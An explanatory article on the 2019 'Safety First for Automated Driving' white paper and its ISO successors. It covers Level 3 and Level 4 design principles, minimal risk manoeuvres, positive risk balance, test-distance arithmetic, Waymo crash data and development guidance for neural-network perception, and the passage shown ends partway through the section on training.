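# The "Safety First for Automated Driving" White Paper and ISO/TR 4804:2020

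## The 2019 white paper and its path from twelve principles to a safe design

"Safety First for Automated Driving" is a white paper on how to design and test cars that drive themselves under limited conditions. Eleven companies published it on 2 July 2019: the car makers Audi, BMW, Daimler, FCA US and Volkswagen, the suppliers Aptiv, Continental and Infineon, and the technology companies Baidu, HERE and Intel. According to the group's presentation slides of the same title (2019), work began in autumn 2018, involved 60 specialists and produced 157 pages. The companies' joint press release, *Automotive and Mobility Industry Leaders Publish First-of-its-Kind Framework* (Ederer), calls the framework "non-binding". The white paper states that it sets neither a minimum nor a maximum standard, and each company kept the right to develop its cars by other processes (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019).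 The group wanted to influence standardisation, and the standards body ISO issued a revised version in 2020.

The paper covers Levels 3 and 4 of the 0-to-5 driving automation scale from SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 2, a car can steer and brake at the same time, but the driver must always watch the road. At Level 3, an automated driving system (ADS) performs the whole driving task while engaged. The person behind the wheel may look away but must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system does not need a person to take over. Level 3 and Level 4 systems work only within an operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and times of day they are designed for.

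The methods come from three existing fields. Functional safety, the subject of the standard ISO 26262, deals with hazards from electrical and electronic faults. Developers define the function, analyse what could go wrong and rate each hazard. Faults that cause wrong steering or braking get the highest rating, ASIL D. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as low sun dazzling a camera. Developers enlarge the set of situations in which the car is known to behave safely, and shrink the sets of known dangerous situations and unknown ones. Cybersecurity deals with deliberate attacks.

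None of the three documents fully covered automated driving in 2019. ISO 26262 grew out of steering, braking and airbag systems and had no clear method for functions that must stay available for safety. The SOTIF document, ISO/PAS 21448, covered only Levels 1 and 2, and the automotive cybersecurity standard was still a draft. Wood and colleagues therefore extrapolated from these documents.

### From principles to architecture

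"Safety First for Automated Driving" starts from the goal that automated cars should crash less than the average human driver. It sets out twelve principles for meeting that goal and translates them into thirteen capabilities the system must have. "Elements" such as sensors and software modules provide these capabilities, and a generic architecture connects the elements.

Four of the principles concern the driving itself. Safe operation requires the system to compensate for the loss of a safety-related component or to reach a safe state with enough time for a handover. Under the safety layer principle, the system must recognise its limits, especially those at which it cannot safely return control to a person, and must act to reduce the risk. The ODD principle requires the system to react when it nears the edge of its domain and to handle the situations that typically arise inside it. Behaviour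 in traffic means obeying traffic rules and driving in a way that other road users can predict.

Four more principles concern the user. User responsibility means that people know which tasks remain theirs and which mode the car is in, and are alert enough to take over. In a vehicle-initiated handover, the request must be clear and manageable, and if nobody responds, the car must perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk. An operator-initiated handover needs an explicit action, so that an accidental touch does not switch the system on or off. Under the principle of interdependency between operator and system, developers should consider how automation affects the driver, including just after automated driving ends. The remaining principles are data recording, security, passive safety (protecting occupants who may sit in new positions) and safety assessment.

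The authors took the principles from six publications, most of them by public bodies:

- a 2017 proposal by a United Nations working group on automated driving
- a 2017 paper by the Association of British Insurers and Thatcham Research
- the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a 2016 collision in Florida between a truck and a car running on automated controls
- US government statistics on the causes of crashes
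- the 2017 report of Germany's ethics commission on automated driving
- the German Road Traffic Act

"Safety First for Automated Driving" cites its six sources together and does not tie any principle to a particular one, so a reader can see how the principles lead to the design but not the reasons for each principle. Passive safety is one of the twelve principles, but the elements described later do not include seat belts or airbags.

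Seven of the thirteen capabilities are labelled fail-safe (FS) and six are labelled fail-degraded (FD). The first six follow the "sense, plan, act" sequence familiar from robotics. The rest cover cases where that sequence stops working properly or a human has to intervene.

| Capability | Main elements that deliver it |
|---|---|
| FS_1 Determine location | Sensors, map, satellite positioning, localisation |
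| FS_2 Perceive relevant objects nearby | Sensors, sensor fusion, localisation |
| FS_3 Predict what those objects will do | Sensor fusion, interpretation and prediction, traffic rules |
| FS_4 Create a collision-free and lawful driving plan | Prediction, traffic rules, drive planning |
| FS_5 Execute the plan | Motion control; steering, brakes, powertrain |
| FS_6 Communicate with other road users | Lights and indicators, radio links to other vehicles and infrastructure |
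| FS_7 Detect that normal performance is falling short | Monitors, mode manager |
| FD_1 Ensure that the operator can take control | Driver monitoring, displays and controls, mode manager |
| FD_2 Detect that the degraded mode is unavailable | Monitors, mode manager |
| FD_3 Change modes safely and keep the operator aware | Mode manager, displays and controls |
| FD_4 React to shortfalls and failures by degrading | Monitors, mode manager |
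| FD_5 Reduce performance when failures occur | Mode manager, drive planning |
| FD_6 Drive in degraded mode within tighter limits | Mode manager, motion control, displays and controls |

A matrix in the white paper links each capability to the principles it serves. Safe mode changes (FD_3) serve eight of the twelve principles and operator control (FD_1) serves seven, while perception and prediction serve three each. Counting links is a crude measure, but it suggests that the authors saw passing control between machine and person as a large part of the safety problem.

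Three of the twenty or so elements are central to the design. One of them, sensor fusion, combines cameras, radar, laser ranging and other inputs into one model of the surroundings. No single sensor type detects, classifies and measures reliably in all conditions, so Wood and colleagues call for at least two and preferably three measuring technologies. The slide version of *Safety First for Automated Driving* calls for at least three. Comparing sensors can also reveal a limitation that the affected sensor cannot detect on its own.

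Monitors check the other elements for poor performance, failures and security events. They also check the degraded mode while the car is still driving normally, to find any fault in this fallback before the car has to rely on it.

Their reports go to the mode manager, which controls whether the ADS may switch on, must degrade or must stop. To do this, it has to establish whether the car is inside its ODD. "Safety First for Automated Driving" treats an error here as a safety matter only if the mode manager wrongly places the car inside the ODD, since the car then goes on driving itself in conditions for which nobody has shown it to be safe. The opposite error makes the system switch off needlessly but safely.

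The generic architecture connects the elements in the order signals flow, from sensors through fusion, prediction and planning to the actuators. "Safety First for Automated Driving" then adds monitors and duplicate elements until the system can lose any single element and keep at least its degraded capability. Duplicates must not fail from a common cause, so developers should separate them and may need to build them differently. The paper's Highway Pilot, a Level 3 example for speeds up to 130 km/h, therefore has a second chain of sensors, fusion, prediction, planning and motion control.

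In this chain of derivation, a link from a principle to a component records that somebody has considered the demand, but testing must show whether the component meets it. The white paper describes the capabilities as necessary but not sufficient, with each product expected to need more. *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a set of Continental slides by Lanyi and Syguda (2019), likewise describes the content as a minimum basis to which any real product must add its own measures. Ederer therefore overstates what the derivation establishes when he presents it as traceability that "proves" automated vehicles to be safer than the average driver.

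### What the system must still do after a failure

The terms fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational are easy to confuse, partly because the white paper uses "fail-safe" in two ways. In its glossary, as in ordinary engineering, a fail-safe system stays in a safe state when something breaks. A Level 2 function can do this by switching itself off, because the driver is already supposed to be watching the road. At Level 3 the driver may be reading, so switching off would be dangerous.

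"Fail-safe" has a different meaning when it describes a capability. The system provides a fail-safe capability in normal operation but is allowed to stop after a failure, either because the loss matters little or because a fail-degraded capability takes over. A fail-degraded capability must continue at a set level of performance until the system can safely switch off. Executing the normal driving plan (FS_5) can be classed as fail-safe only because the system can still drive in degraded mode (FD_6).

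Fail-operational, the most demanding of the terms, means full and safe service despite a failure. The safe operation principle requires it only for safety-related functions and components. "Safety First for Automated Driving" gives the example of power steering with a second, independent set of electronics. However, it describes that steering as continuing with reduced but sufficient performance, which is fail-degraded under its glossary, so the two terms are less distinct in the text than in the definitions.

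A minimal risk manoeuvre brings the car to a safe end point, called a minimal risk condition. "Safety First for Automated Driving" notes that the usual definition of this condition covered only a standstill, and widens it to three cases: the operator has taken over, the vehicle continues in limited operation, or operation has ended in a state that allows the system to switch off. Only limited operation is temporary rather than final, and how long it may last depends on which capabilities remain.

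Five manoeuvres lead to these conditions. The system can request a takeover, move into limited operation, or stop in one of three ways: comfortably, quickly after a severe failure, or as an emergency after a rare and severe one. A car may perform several in succession. If dirt impairs a sensor on the Highway Pilot, the car can slow to 80 km/h and return to normal driving once the sensor is clean. Under the wider definition, driving at this reduced speed counts as a minimal risk condition, so the car need not stop on the motorway after a partial failure.

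### A worked example: the Traffic Jam Pilot

The simplest of the paper's four examples is the Traffic Jam Pilot, a Level 3 system for private cars. It drives at up to 60 km/h on roads with separated carriageways, and only behind another vehicle. It does not change lanes or enter construction sites, and it works only in daylight, in dry conditions and at temperatures above freezing. The driver needs a licence and must stay fit to take over.

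These limits make the engineering easier. To determine its location (FS_1), the car mainly has to detect that it is on a motorway, and a camera that recognises the type of road might be enough for that. Prediction (FS_3) can start from the assumption that the vehicle ahead will carry on as it is unless something changes. Pedestrians are outside the ODD, but the sensors should still be able to detect them, since a person on the carriageway means that the assumptions have failed.

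Now suppose that rain begins and the driver ignores the request to take over. The authors do not narrate this case, but their definitions determine most of the sequence:

1. The system detects that its operating conditions are ending (FS_7 covers environmental conditions), and the mode manager selects the first manoeuvre, TJP_MRM_1.1: issue a takeover request and check whether the driver responds.
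2. The displays and warnings make the request and the current mode clear (FD_3), while driver monitoring checks, for instance, whether the driver's eyes are open and whether anyone is in the driver's seat (FD_1). A takeover at this point would bring the car to condition TJP_MRC_1.1, "driver has taken over control", and the system would switch off.
3. No takeover comes. The Traffic Jam Pilot has no limited-operation condition to fall back on, so the mode manager's reaction (FD_4) can only be to end operation.
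4. Drive planning produces a plan for the stop under the reduced limits (FD_5), and the car carries it out (FD_6). This is manoeuvre TJP_MRM_3.1: slow down until the car is stationary in its lane, braking as needed to avoid the vehicle ahead.
5. The car reaches condition TJP_MRC_3.1, stopped in lane, and only then may the system deactivate. Until that moment monitors have been checking that the degraded mode is available (FD_2).

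The white paper's handover principle is stricter than SAE's scheme because it makes the system responsible for a safe ending even when the human fallback fails. In the SAE table that Wood and colleagues reproduce, the Level 3 user decides whether and how to reach a minimal risk condition, and the system only has to disengage at an appropriate time after asking the user to take over.

The example's definition does not specify how many seconds the driver has to respond. A later passage in the same appendix describes a different stop, with fixed deceleration along the last valid path, under a label (TJP_MRM_1.3) that the definition does not contain. Braking in response to the vehicle ahead requires working sensors. Fixed deceleration along a stored path could work after the sensors fail, but the vehicle would not react to anything new. The two versions may be meant for different failures, but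 "Safety First for Automated Driving" does not say so.

Stopping in lane also has a weakness that the example doesn't cover. A clearing jam can prompt a takeover request, just as rain can, and the car then stops while the traffic around it is speeding up. The Level 4 Urban Pilot has a better manoeuvre, in which it continues at 15 km/h to a safe place away from junctions and railway tracks.

### Safety against availability

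Tighter restrictions on a system's operational design domain (ODD) make it easier to argue that the system is safe, but they also make the system less useful. Wood and colleagues treat this as a real conflict between safety and availability. An overly cautious design is available so rarely that its users get neither the comfort nor the safety benefit, while an overly permissive one is always available but not safe enough. They found no standard that adequately relates the two properties, and they propose analysing driving scenarios one by one to find an ODD that is restricted but optimised.

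Restricting the ODD reduces availability, as do safety mechanisms that are too complex or too sensitive, too few types of sensor, and displays that confuse the driver. *Safety First for Automated Driving* warns that a car that drives too defensively may confuse other road users and so contribute to an incident, and that planning for the worst case at every moment can create other risks. It proposes that the car plan for the worst *reasonable* behaviour of others. For example, the car should cross a junction on green without stopping, while remaining prepared for a pedestrian who walks on red.

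The Traffic Jam Pilot sits at the restricted end of this range, as did the first products. Daimler, since renamed Mercedes-Benz, and BMW both later sold Level 3 systems. Daimler's Drive Pilot, usable mainly in motorway congestion, won German approval at the end of 2021 and reached Nevada and California in 2023. According to the Chinese news report *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (凤凰网, 2026), by November 2026 Mercedes had dropped it from the new S-Class as too limited in practice and planned to skip to Level 4. Padeanu (2026), in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*, reported that BMW had left its system off the facelifted 7 Series for lack of demand but was still developing it.

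These reasons are commercial and are weak evidence of whether the design method produces safe cars. But they support the white paper's warning about availability, that a system with a narrow ODD can lose customers who would have used it.

### Safety against security

Safety engineers plan for accidents and random faults, while security engineers plan for an opponent who adapts, so a measure that works for one purpose can fail for the other. The paper's clearest example is the cyclic redundancy check, a short number that the sender computes from a message by a fixed formula. The receiver repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that noise or a faulty wire has corrupted the data. But an attacker who forges a message can compute the matching number for it. Security therefore needs a code that depends on a secret key, along with a check on where the message came from.

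Cryptographic protection takes computing power, and safety functions need their data within short, predictable deadlines. "Safety First for Automated Driving" acknowledges that meeting both demands will use resources and influence the architecture.

Degraded modes create a harder conflict between safety and security. Safety engineers consider entering one the correct response to trouble, but Wood and colleagues point out that it may also give an attacker an advantage, which is why security engineers try to avoid any loss of availability. They do not work through a case, but the Traffic Jam Pilot suggests one. An attacker might be able to block a motorway by interfering with the forward sensor on several cars, without taking control of the steering. The monitors would correctly report the failure, and each car would stop in its lane.

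Redundancy improves both safety and security. When the system compares several types of sensor, an attacker has to deceive all of them consistently, and a separate safety system can keep working after another is compromised. This protection is only partial, because an attacker who wants to stop the car does not need to make the sensors agree.

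## Positive risk balance and the testing meant to demonstrate it

The design method has one overall goal, a positive risk balance, which means that automated vehicles should cause less total harm than human drivers do. The goal comes from Germany's ethics commission on automated driving. The commission's 2017 report opposed licensing automated systems unless they promised "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving", according to Koopman and Widen's *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). If a system met that condition, the commission was willing to accept the risks that technology could not remove.

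"Safety First for Automated Driving" limits the comparison to driving within the same ODD and to severe hazards, such as collisions and leaving the road. The cars are meant to do better than the average human driver at avoiding these hazards or reducing the harm. The comparison includes short periods before and after a handover, so a company could not improve its record by returning control a moment before a crash.

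ISO defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. This differs from a positive risk balance because it requires that no risk remains that society would judge unacceptable, whatever the total risk. Suppose an automated car rolls through stop signs but has fewer crashes overall than human drivers. It has a positive risk balance, yet a regulator could still call the rolling stops unreasonable. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of Tesla vehicles for this behaviour and describe absence of unreasonable risk as the prevailing criterion in the US and the EU.

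### The argument for the goal

The case for a positive risk balance in "Safety First for Automated Driving" has four steps:

1. Human error contributes to nearly all crashes, so automation could prevent many of them.
2. Automated cars will still have some crashes, so the target cannot be zero.
3. The total across all situations is therefore what counts. A "slightly negative safety balance" in rare, improbable scenarios may be acceptable if the total is still better than for human drivers.
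4. Testing and monitoring can show that the total is better.

"Safety First for Automated Driving" cites US statistics that attribute 94% of serious crashes to human error and German statistics that attribute over 98% of all crashes to it, "at least in part". That qualification matters because a bad road or a worn tyre may have contributed to the same crash. Neither figure measures how many crashes a computer would avoid, since a computer could make some of the same mistakes as a person, such as overlooking a pedestrian in dark clothing.

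Crash statistics also omit the crashes that people prevent. Koopman and Widen emphasize drivers who slow down because someone else is about to run a red light. An automated car has to match that skill before it gains anything from never being drunk or tired. Wood and colleagues themselves observe that people drive reasonably well, with one crash of any severity per 300,000 km. Over the 700,000 km they give for a driving lifetime, that is between two and three crashes. The 94% and 98% figures show room for improvement, but they are poor evidence of how much improvement automation will deliver.

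Adding up harm across all situations can also hide an increase in harm to one group. For example, human drivers in a city might have 1,000 injury crashes a year, 50 of them involving cyclists, while automated cars covering the same distance have 700, 80 of them involving cyclists. Total injury crashes would fall by 30%, but those involving cyclists would rise by 60%.

This system has a positive risk balance. The allowance for rare scenarios does not seem to cover it, since cyclists are common in cities and 60% is not slight. But the goal sets no separate limit for any group of road users, and Wood and colleagues do not define "slightly" or "rare". Koopman and Widen consider a positive balance necessary but insufficient, partly because it allows such transfers of risk. They cite a 2020 European Commission ethics report, which recommended that no category of road user face more harm, even if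 total harm falls.

Rejecting the system would spare cyclists 30 crashes but lead to 330 more among everyone else, which is a serious drawback. However, the cyclists bear an added risk from cars they are not using, and the developer may have a better option, such as keeping the cars off busy cycling routes until detection improves. Unlike a limit on the total alone, a limit for each group would push developers to look for such options.

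### How much better than average?

A week after the white paper was published, Thierry Coq (2019), in *Interesting new publication about safety for autonomous vehicles*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, objected that the average driver was too low a standard. Functional safety engineers normally assume that a human action cuts a risk to a tenth, while the most demanding grade of automatic protection must cut it to a ten-thousandth. Coq therefore expected automated cars to be safer than 99.99% of drivers.

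Coq conflates having a ten-thousandth of the risk with outperforming 99.99% of drivers. But the objection may be stronger than Coq made it. If a minority of drunk or reckless drivers cause a large share of crashes, they pull the average down, and most drivers are better than average. A system that barely beat the average would then be worse than most of the drivers it replaced.

Replying in the thread, Scharpf (2019) argued that driving is continuous, so the better comparison is with failures per hour. Scharpf also pointed out that other layers of protection can stop a failure from becoming a crash. The lowest industrial grade allows less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. At an assumed 50 km/h, one crash per 300,000 km is one every 6,000 hours, which falls far short of that grade. But the white paper's figure for fatal crashes on the German Autobahn is one per 661 million km,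 or one every 6.6 million hours at 100 km/h, which is far better than the grade requires. Whether human driving is a low bar depends heavily on which outcome one counts.

The public may also expect automated cars to be safer than the average human driver. Koopman and Widen cite research in which people would tolerate a system four to five times as safe as a human driver, but wanted it to be a hundred times as safe before they would broadly accept it. Other researchers have argued for releasing cars that are only 10% better than human drivers, because waiting would lead to more deaths.

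Engineers at BMW, one of the companies behind the white paper, later proposed a way to quantify the goal, within a process adapted from drug approval. They measure safety as distance driven per collision and require a higher value for the automated car than for human drivers. The human baseline includes crashes outside the ODD that the system would affect. For example, a car limited to 130 km/h prevents crashes that human drivers would have at 180 km/h.

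The BMW engineers found that the average distance between fatal crashes involving cars on German motorways ranged over the years from 591 to 782 million km. They therefore set the target two standard deviations above the average and recommended a further safety factor for uncertainty in the design. This partly answers Coq, since the target is higher than the average. But the margin mainly protects against errors in the measured average, and it does not settle how much safer than people a machine should be.

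### How far would a test car have to drive?

If fatal crashes happen independently, at a constant rate of one per *D* kilometres, the chance of driving *d* kilometres without one is e^(−d/D). To be 95% confident that a system is at least as safe as the benchmark, testers need a distance over which a system only as safe as the benchmark would have a 5% chance of no fatal crashes. If the benchmark is one fatal crash per *D* kilometres, that distance is *D* × ln 20, about three times *D*.

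The table applies this to the three benchmarks in "Safety First for Automated Driving". The last column shows the expected number of crashes in 5 million km, an example of "several million", for a car that only matches the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Average distance between crashes | Crash-free distance for 95% confidence | Expected crashes in 5 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash | 300,000 km | 0.9 million km | 17 |
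| Fatal crash, US | 228 million km | 683 million km | 0.02 |
| Fatal crash, Autobahn | 661 million km | 1.98 billion km | 0.008 |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 100 km/h would need almost 23 years to cover 1.98 billion km. Even a system with half the human rate of fatal crashes would probably fail the test, because it would have only a 22% chance of covering that distance without one. A system that matched human drivers would have three fatal crashes on average over that distance, so the test itself would put the public at risk.

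"Safety First for Automated Driving" proposes "several million kilometers" of real driving to develop and validate the Highway Pilot, its Level 3 motorway example. It bases this distance on the principle that a Level 3 system should get at least as much road testing as current Level 2 systems, and does not derive it from a crash rate.

Five million kilometres of driving would provide a good deal of evidence about ordinary crashes but almost none about deaths. If the car had eight crashes where the benchmark predicts 17, the probability of so few by luck would be below 2%. (The 300,000 km figure is not specific to motorways, so a real test would need a better baseline.) But a system ten times as deadly as human drivers on the Autobahn would have a 93% chance of driving five million kilometres without a fatal crash.

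"Safety First for Automated Driving" quotes an estimate that a purely statistical test could take hundreds of millions or even hundreds of billions of miles, and concludes that road testing alone cannot give high confidence about injuries and deaths. The system must also stay stable during validation. If engineers change a function, they have to repeat every test the change may have affected.

### Five challenges and the proposed test strategy

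Verification checks whether the system meets its written requirements, while validation checks whether it is safe in its intended use, including in situations nobody anticipated. "Safety First for Automated Driving" identifies five challenges that Level 3 and Level 4 systems add to verification and validation.

| Challenge | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| Show a positive risk balance when no driver is supervising | Combine road driving, scenario tests and monitoring after release |
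| Show that handovers to a driver are safe | Start in driving simulators, then move to test tracks and public roads |
| Find situations that do not yet occur in traffic | Simulate many automated and human-driven vehicles together; watch how people react to automated cars |
| Cover many versions of hardware and software | Trace each change to the capabilities it affects and retest those |
| Validate components that learn from data | Control the design process as well as testing the result |

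The handover tests expose people to risk gradually. Simulation first finds the worst traffic situations, and volunteers then face them in a driving simulator. On the test track, a safety driver accompanies the system first, then expert drivers, then trained customers, and the speed and other limits rise in steps. The tests move to public roads only after this. Some of them must also cover long-term use, because a driver who has relied on the system for months may pay less attention than a volunteer on the first day.

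Each kind of test for driving without human help covers a weakness of another. Road tests expose the real car to real traffic, but may never produce the most dangerous combinations of conditions. Scenario tests can produce those combinations, but only the ones engineers already know about. "Safety First for Automated Driving" gives the example of heavy fog, which a test track cannot reproduce and for which a simulation with an imperfect sensor model has limited value. Monitoring after release covers far more driving, but by then customers are exposed to whatever the earlier tests missed.

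Several techniques reduce the distance needed. One is to group similar situations into equivalence classes, so that a few tests can represent each class. Engineers can describe a situation in six layers: the road, its signs and markings, temporary changes such as roadworks, other road users, the weather and light, and digital information such as maps. Testers can also count early warning signs, such as traffic violations, which are much more common than crashes.

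Another technique is to test parts of the system separately. Suppose two kinds of sensor each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 encounters. If their failures are independent, both miss it once in 100 million. By the rule of three above, checking each sensor takes about 30,000 encounters without a miss, while checking the pair directly takes 300 million. But if fog blinds both at once, their failures are not independent, and the pair is much less safe than this calculation suggests. "Safety First for Automated Driving" therefore asks for evidence that failures are independent.

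Simulation has a similar limitation. It could support a statistical claim directly if its models were accurate enough and its scenarios matched the mix found in real traffic. Wood and colleagues consider this difficult to achieve and conclude that simulation cannot replace all road testing.

These techniques reduce the test driving needed by assuming that one situation represents its class, that failures are independent, or that a simulated camera behaves like a real one. Testing these assumptions is far more practical than driving two billion kilometres. But when the car goes on sale, the claim that it will kill fewer people than human drivers do is still a prediction.

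In their press release, the companies claimed that traceability "proves" safety. In the test strategy, traceability has the more limited purpose of showing engineers what they must retest after changing a line of code. Wood and colleagues write of maximising the evidence for a positive risk balance, and say that complete confidence in any given level of reliability is impossible. They also describe their methods for deciding how much testing is enough as a rough outline, and suggest developing them in a later joint publication.

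### Results from a driverless fleet

The largest body of evidence discussed here comes from Waymo, which runs Level 4 robotaxis in US cities. Waymo was not one of the eleven companies behind the white paper, so its record shows what automated driving can achieve but does not test the paper's method.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven more than 270 million miles (about 437 million km) without a human driver in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It reported 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human benchmarks for the same distance and areas, a difference of 841 crashes. It also reported 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, a difference of 55, which implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The counts include crashes that were other people's fault.

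An independent study found a smaller but still large advantage. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same four cities. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. The risk balance was therefore positive overall despite being negative in Austin, where residents might reasonably care more about the local figure.

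eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that an earlier study of 56 million miles found 82% fewer crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists and 92% fewer with pedestrians. The hypothetical transfer of risk to cyclists is possible in principle but does not appear in Waymo's totals.

Koopman and Widen also caution that a new automated car may look safer than the average car simply because it has newer equipment, such as automatic emergency braking. That equipment could even hide a computer driver that is worse than a person would be in the same vehicle. An insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, described in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), reduces this concern. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers overall and still 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars with modern assistance systems.

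The fleet data have other limits. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), researchers can calculate crash rates only for companies that publish their mileage. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. Their record is therefore weak evidence about the safety of a Level 3 car at 130 km/h on a motorway, and it includes no handovers to a driver who has been reading.

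Deaths remain the hardest outcome to judge because so few are expected. At the white paper's US rate, human drivers would have about two fatal crashes in 437 million km. Koopman and Widen use a rate of one death per 74 million miles, which gives nearly four deaths. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would still have about a 15% chance of no fatal crashes at the first rate and 3% at the second. Waymo's software also changed over that distance, so the total does not describe one fixed system. And since every car in a fleet runs the same software, a faulty update could cause many severe crashes at once, which a calculation that assumes independent crashes does not account for.

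### From one goal to a choice of criteria

ISO's technical report ISO/TR 4804, *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (2020), adds avoidance of unreasonable risk as a second overall goal alongside a positive risk balance. Both goals appear in the safety vision and in the first testing challenge, which now calls for demonstrating the two together statistically. The definition of positive risk balance now centres on sufficiently reducing the remaining risk of taking part in traffic, and a note adds the expectation of fewer crashes on average than human drivers have.

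ISO also separates two kinds of evidence. Leading measures, which developers collect before release, indicate that a system is on course for a positive risk balance. Lagging measures, such as crash statistics after release, confirm that it has achieved one. This distinction is more consistent with the arithmetic than the press release was, because the cars must drive an enormous distance before crash statistics can confirm a positive risk balance for deaths.

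The 2025 successor, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, instead addresses the question through risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which developers may treat the remaining risk as acceptable. Its example solutions include absence of unreasonable risk and a quantitative risk balance, and it gives calculating collision rates as one example of validation. The comparison with human drivers, previously the purpose of the whole method, is thus now one way of setting a criterion. A developer worried about cyclists could set a separate limit on the risk to them alongside the overall balance.

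## Guidance on neural networks and other machine-learning components

A car that has to recognise pedestrians will almost certainly use a deep neural network (DNN), a many-layered model that learns from data instead of following rules written by engineers. According to Wood and colleagues, as of 2019 no safety standard in any industry had explicitly covered how to collect data for such a model, measure its performance or handle its uncertainty. When a network overlooks a pedestrian, usually nothing has broken, so *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) treats the problem as one of safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

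Wood and colleagues write that machine-learned components "cannot be decomposed and need to be tested as a whole". In ordinary software, an engineer can trace a requirement to the code that implements it and test that code. A neural network spreads what it has learned about pedestrians over millions of numerical weights, and an engineer can't identify which ones handle pedestrians in dark coats. Retraining can change every weight, so the developer has to retest the whole network, which weakens the white paper's plan to retest only the capabilities that a software change affects.

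The white paper also blames the "non-deterministic behavior" of machine learning, but this is less convincing because a trained network normally gives the same output each time it receives the same image. The bigger problem is that a slightly different image can produce a very different output, as Nolte, Salem and colleagues explain in *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025).

Because testing alone is not enough, "Safety First for Automated Driving" recommends that developers also control the design process. Appendix B describes such a process in about 15 pages, offering possible solutions rather than a complete one.

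### Following one detector through the process

The appendix uses the example of a 3D object detector that receives camera images, laser distance measurements or both. For each object, it returns a box with a position and size, a class such as "pedestrian", and a confidence value. The four development steps produce 22 safety artefacts, which are documents, data and results that can serve as evidence of safety.

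| Step | What the developer decides | Main safety artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| Define | What to detect, how reliably and in which conditions | Specifications for the data, labels, network requirements and performance measures |
| Specify | Which data to use; how to design the network and the software around it | Labelled data, labelling quality report, architecture specification, code for observers |
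| Develop and evaluate | How to train, test and compress the network | Training settings and baseline, test reports, evaluation of observers |
| Deploy and monitor | What to watch after release and when to retrain | Records of performance, unusual cases and shifts in the data |

In the define step, developers turn a goal such as "do not hit pedestrians" into something they can measure. They choose the classes of object, the areas of the road to cover, the detection rate and the time allowed for each image. "Safety First for Automated Driving" presents these choices as questions and does not set a required detection rate.

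A detector can score well on a badly chosen measure and still be dangerous. Suppose it must find 99% of pedestrians in each image, and the camera takes ten images a second. If misses are independent, the chance of missing someone in three successive images is one in a million. But if the network has trouble with dark coats, it may miss the same person in every image until the car hits them, and still score 99% overall. The appendix lists the behaviour of outputs over time as something to specify, and the risk of such repeated misses is a good reason to include it.

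#### Data and labels

In the specify step, developers divide their data into separate training, validation and test sets. They train the network on the first, monitor its training with the second, and evaluate the finished network on the third. ("Validation" has a narrower meaning here than in the validation of a whole car.) The pedestrians in the data should vary in size, position, pose and clothing, and the scenes in lighting, weather and background. Some scenes should contain no pedestrians, so that the network learns what is not a pedestrian. Developers can add artificial images of rare cases, but most of the data should be real.

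"Safety First for Automated Driving" recommends a uniform distribution across driving conditions, which gives the network far more examples of rare conditions than ordinary driving would. This helps with training but distorts the test score. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and 10% on rainy nights. A test set with equal numbers of each gives a miss rate of 5.5%, but if rainy nights account for 2% of encounters on the road, the true rate is about 1.2%. Neither average shows the 10% miss rate on rainy nights, so developers need a separate result for each condition and an estimate of how common that condition is.

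People labeling the data may overlook an object, draw its box in the wrong place or label one partly hidden object as two. The classes also have to be at the right level of detail. A network will do badly if it has to separate children from adults, according to Wood and colleagues, but the single class "dynamic object" gives the planning software too little information to react safely. Annotators also have to follow the same rule on whether a person on a Segway is a pedestrian or a cyclist.

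To save work, developers may let an existing network propose labels for people to correct. The appendix doesn't discuss the risk that the existing network, the annotators and the new detector all overlook the same pedestrian, in which case the test will count the detector's miss as a correct answer. Having people label a sample of images without seeing the proposed labels would help to find such cases.

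#### Observers and confidence

Developers also design the surrounding software on the assumption that the network will sometimes fail. Programs called observers run alongside it and supervise its behaviour. One kind checks whether outputs are plausible, so it might reject the detection of a pedestrian four metres tall. Another checks whether the input resembles the training data. A third uses saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced the output, to check whether the network responded to the pedestrian or to something in the background.

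The network's uncertainty can also serve as a warning. Some uncertainty comes from the scene, such as when fog hides a person, and more training will not remove it. The rest comes from gaps in what the network has learned, which more data could fill. One technique for estimating uncertainty, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the same image through the network several times with random parts of the network switched off. If the results differ widely, the system should rely on them less.

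These checks are much better at catching false detections than missed ones. If the network misses a pedestrian, a plausibility check on its output has no detection to test. Combining the outputs of several networks may not help either if they were all trained on the same data. A different type of sensor gives better protection, as does a simple rule-based function that brakes for any obstacle, whatever its class. The appendix also suggests a "doer/checker" design, in which a checker takes over when the main function leaves a region defined as safe. This design requires developers to define the region's boundary precisely.

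#### Training, testing and release

During training, a formula called the loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average error. A simple loss function may penalise missing a pedestrian ten metres ahead no more than missing one far away on the pavement. Wood and colleagues therefore suggest adding terms that represent safety requirements, and testing the network against those requirements whether or not the terms are added.

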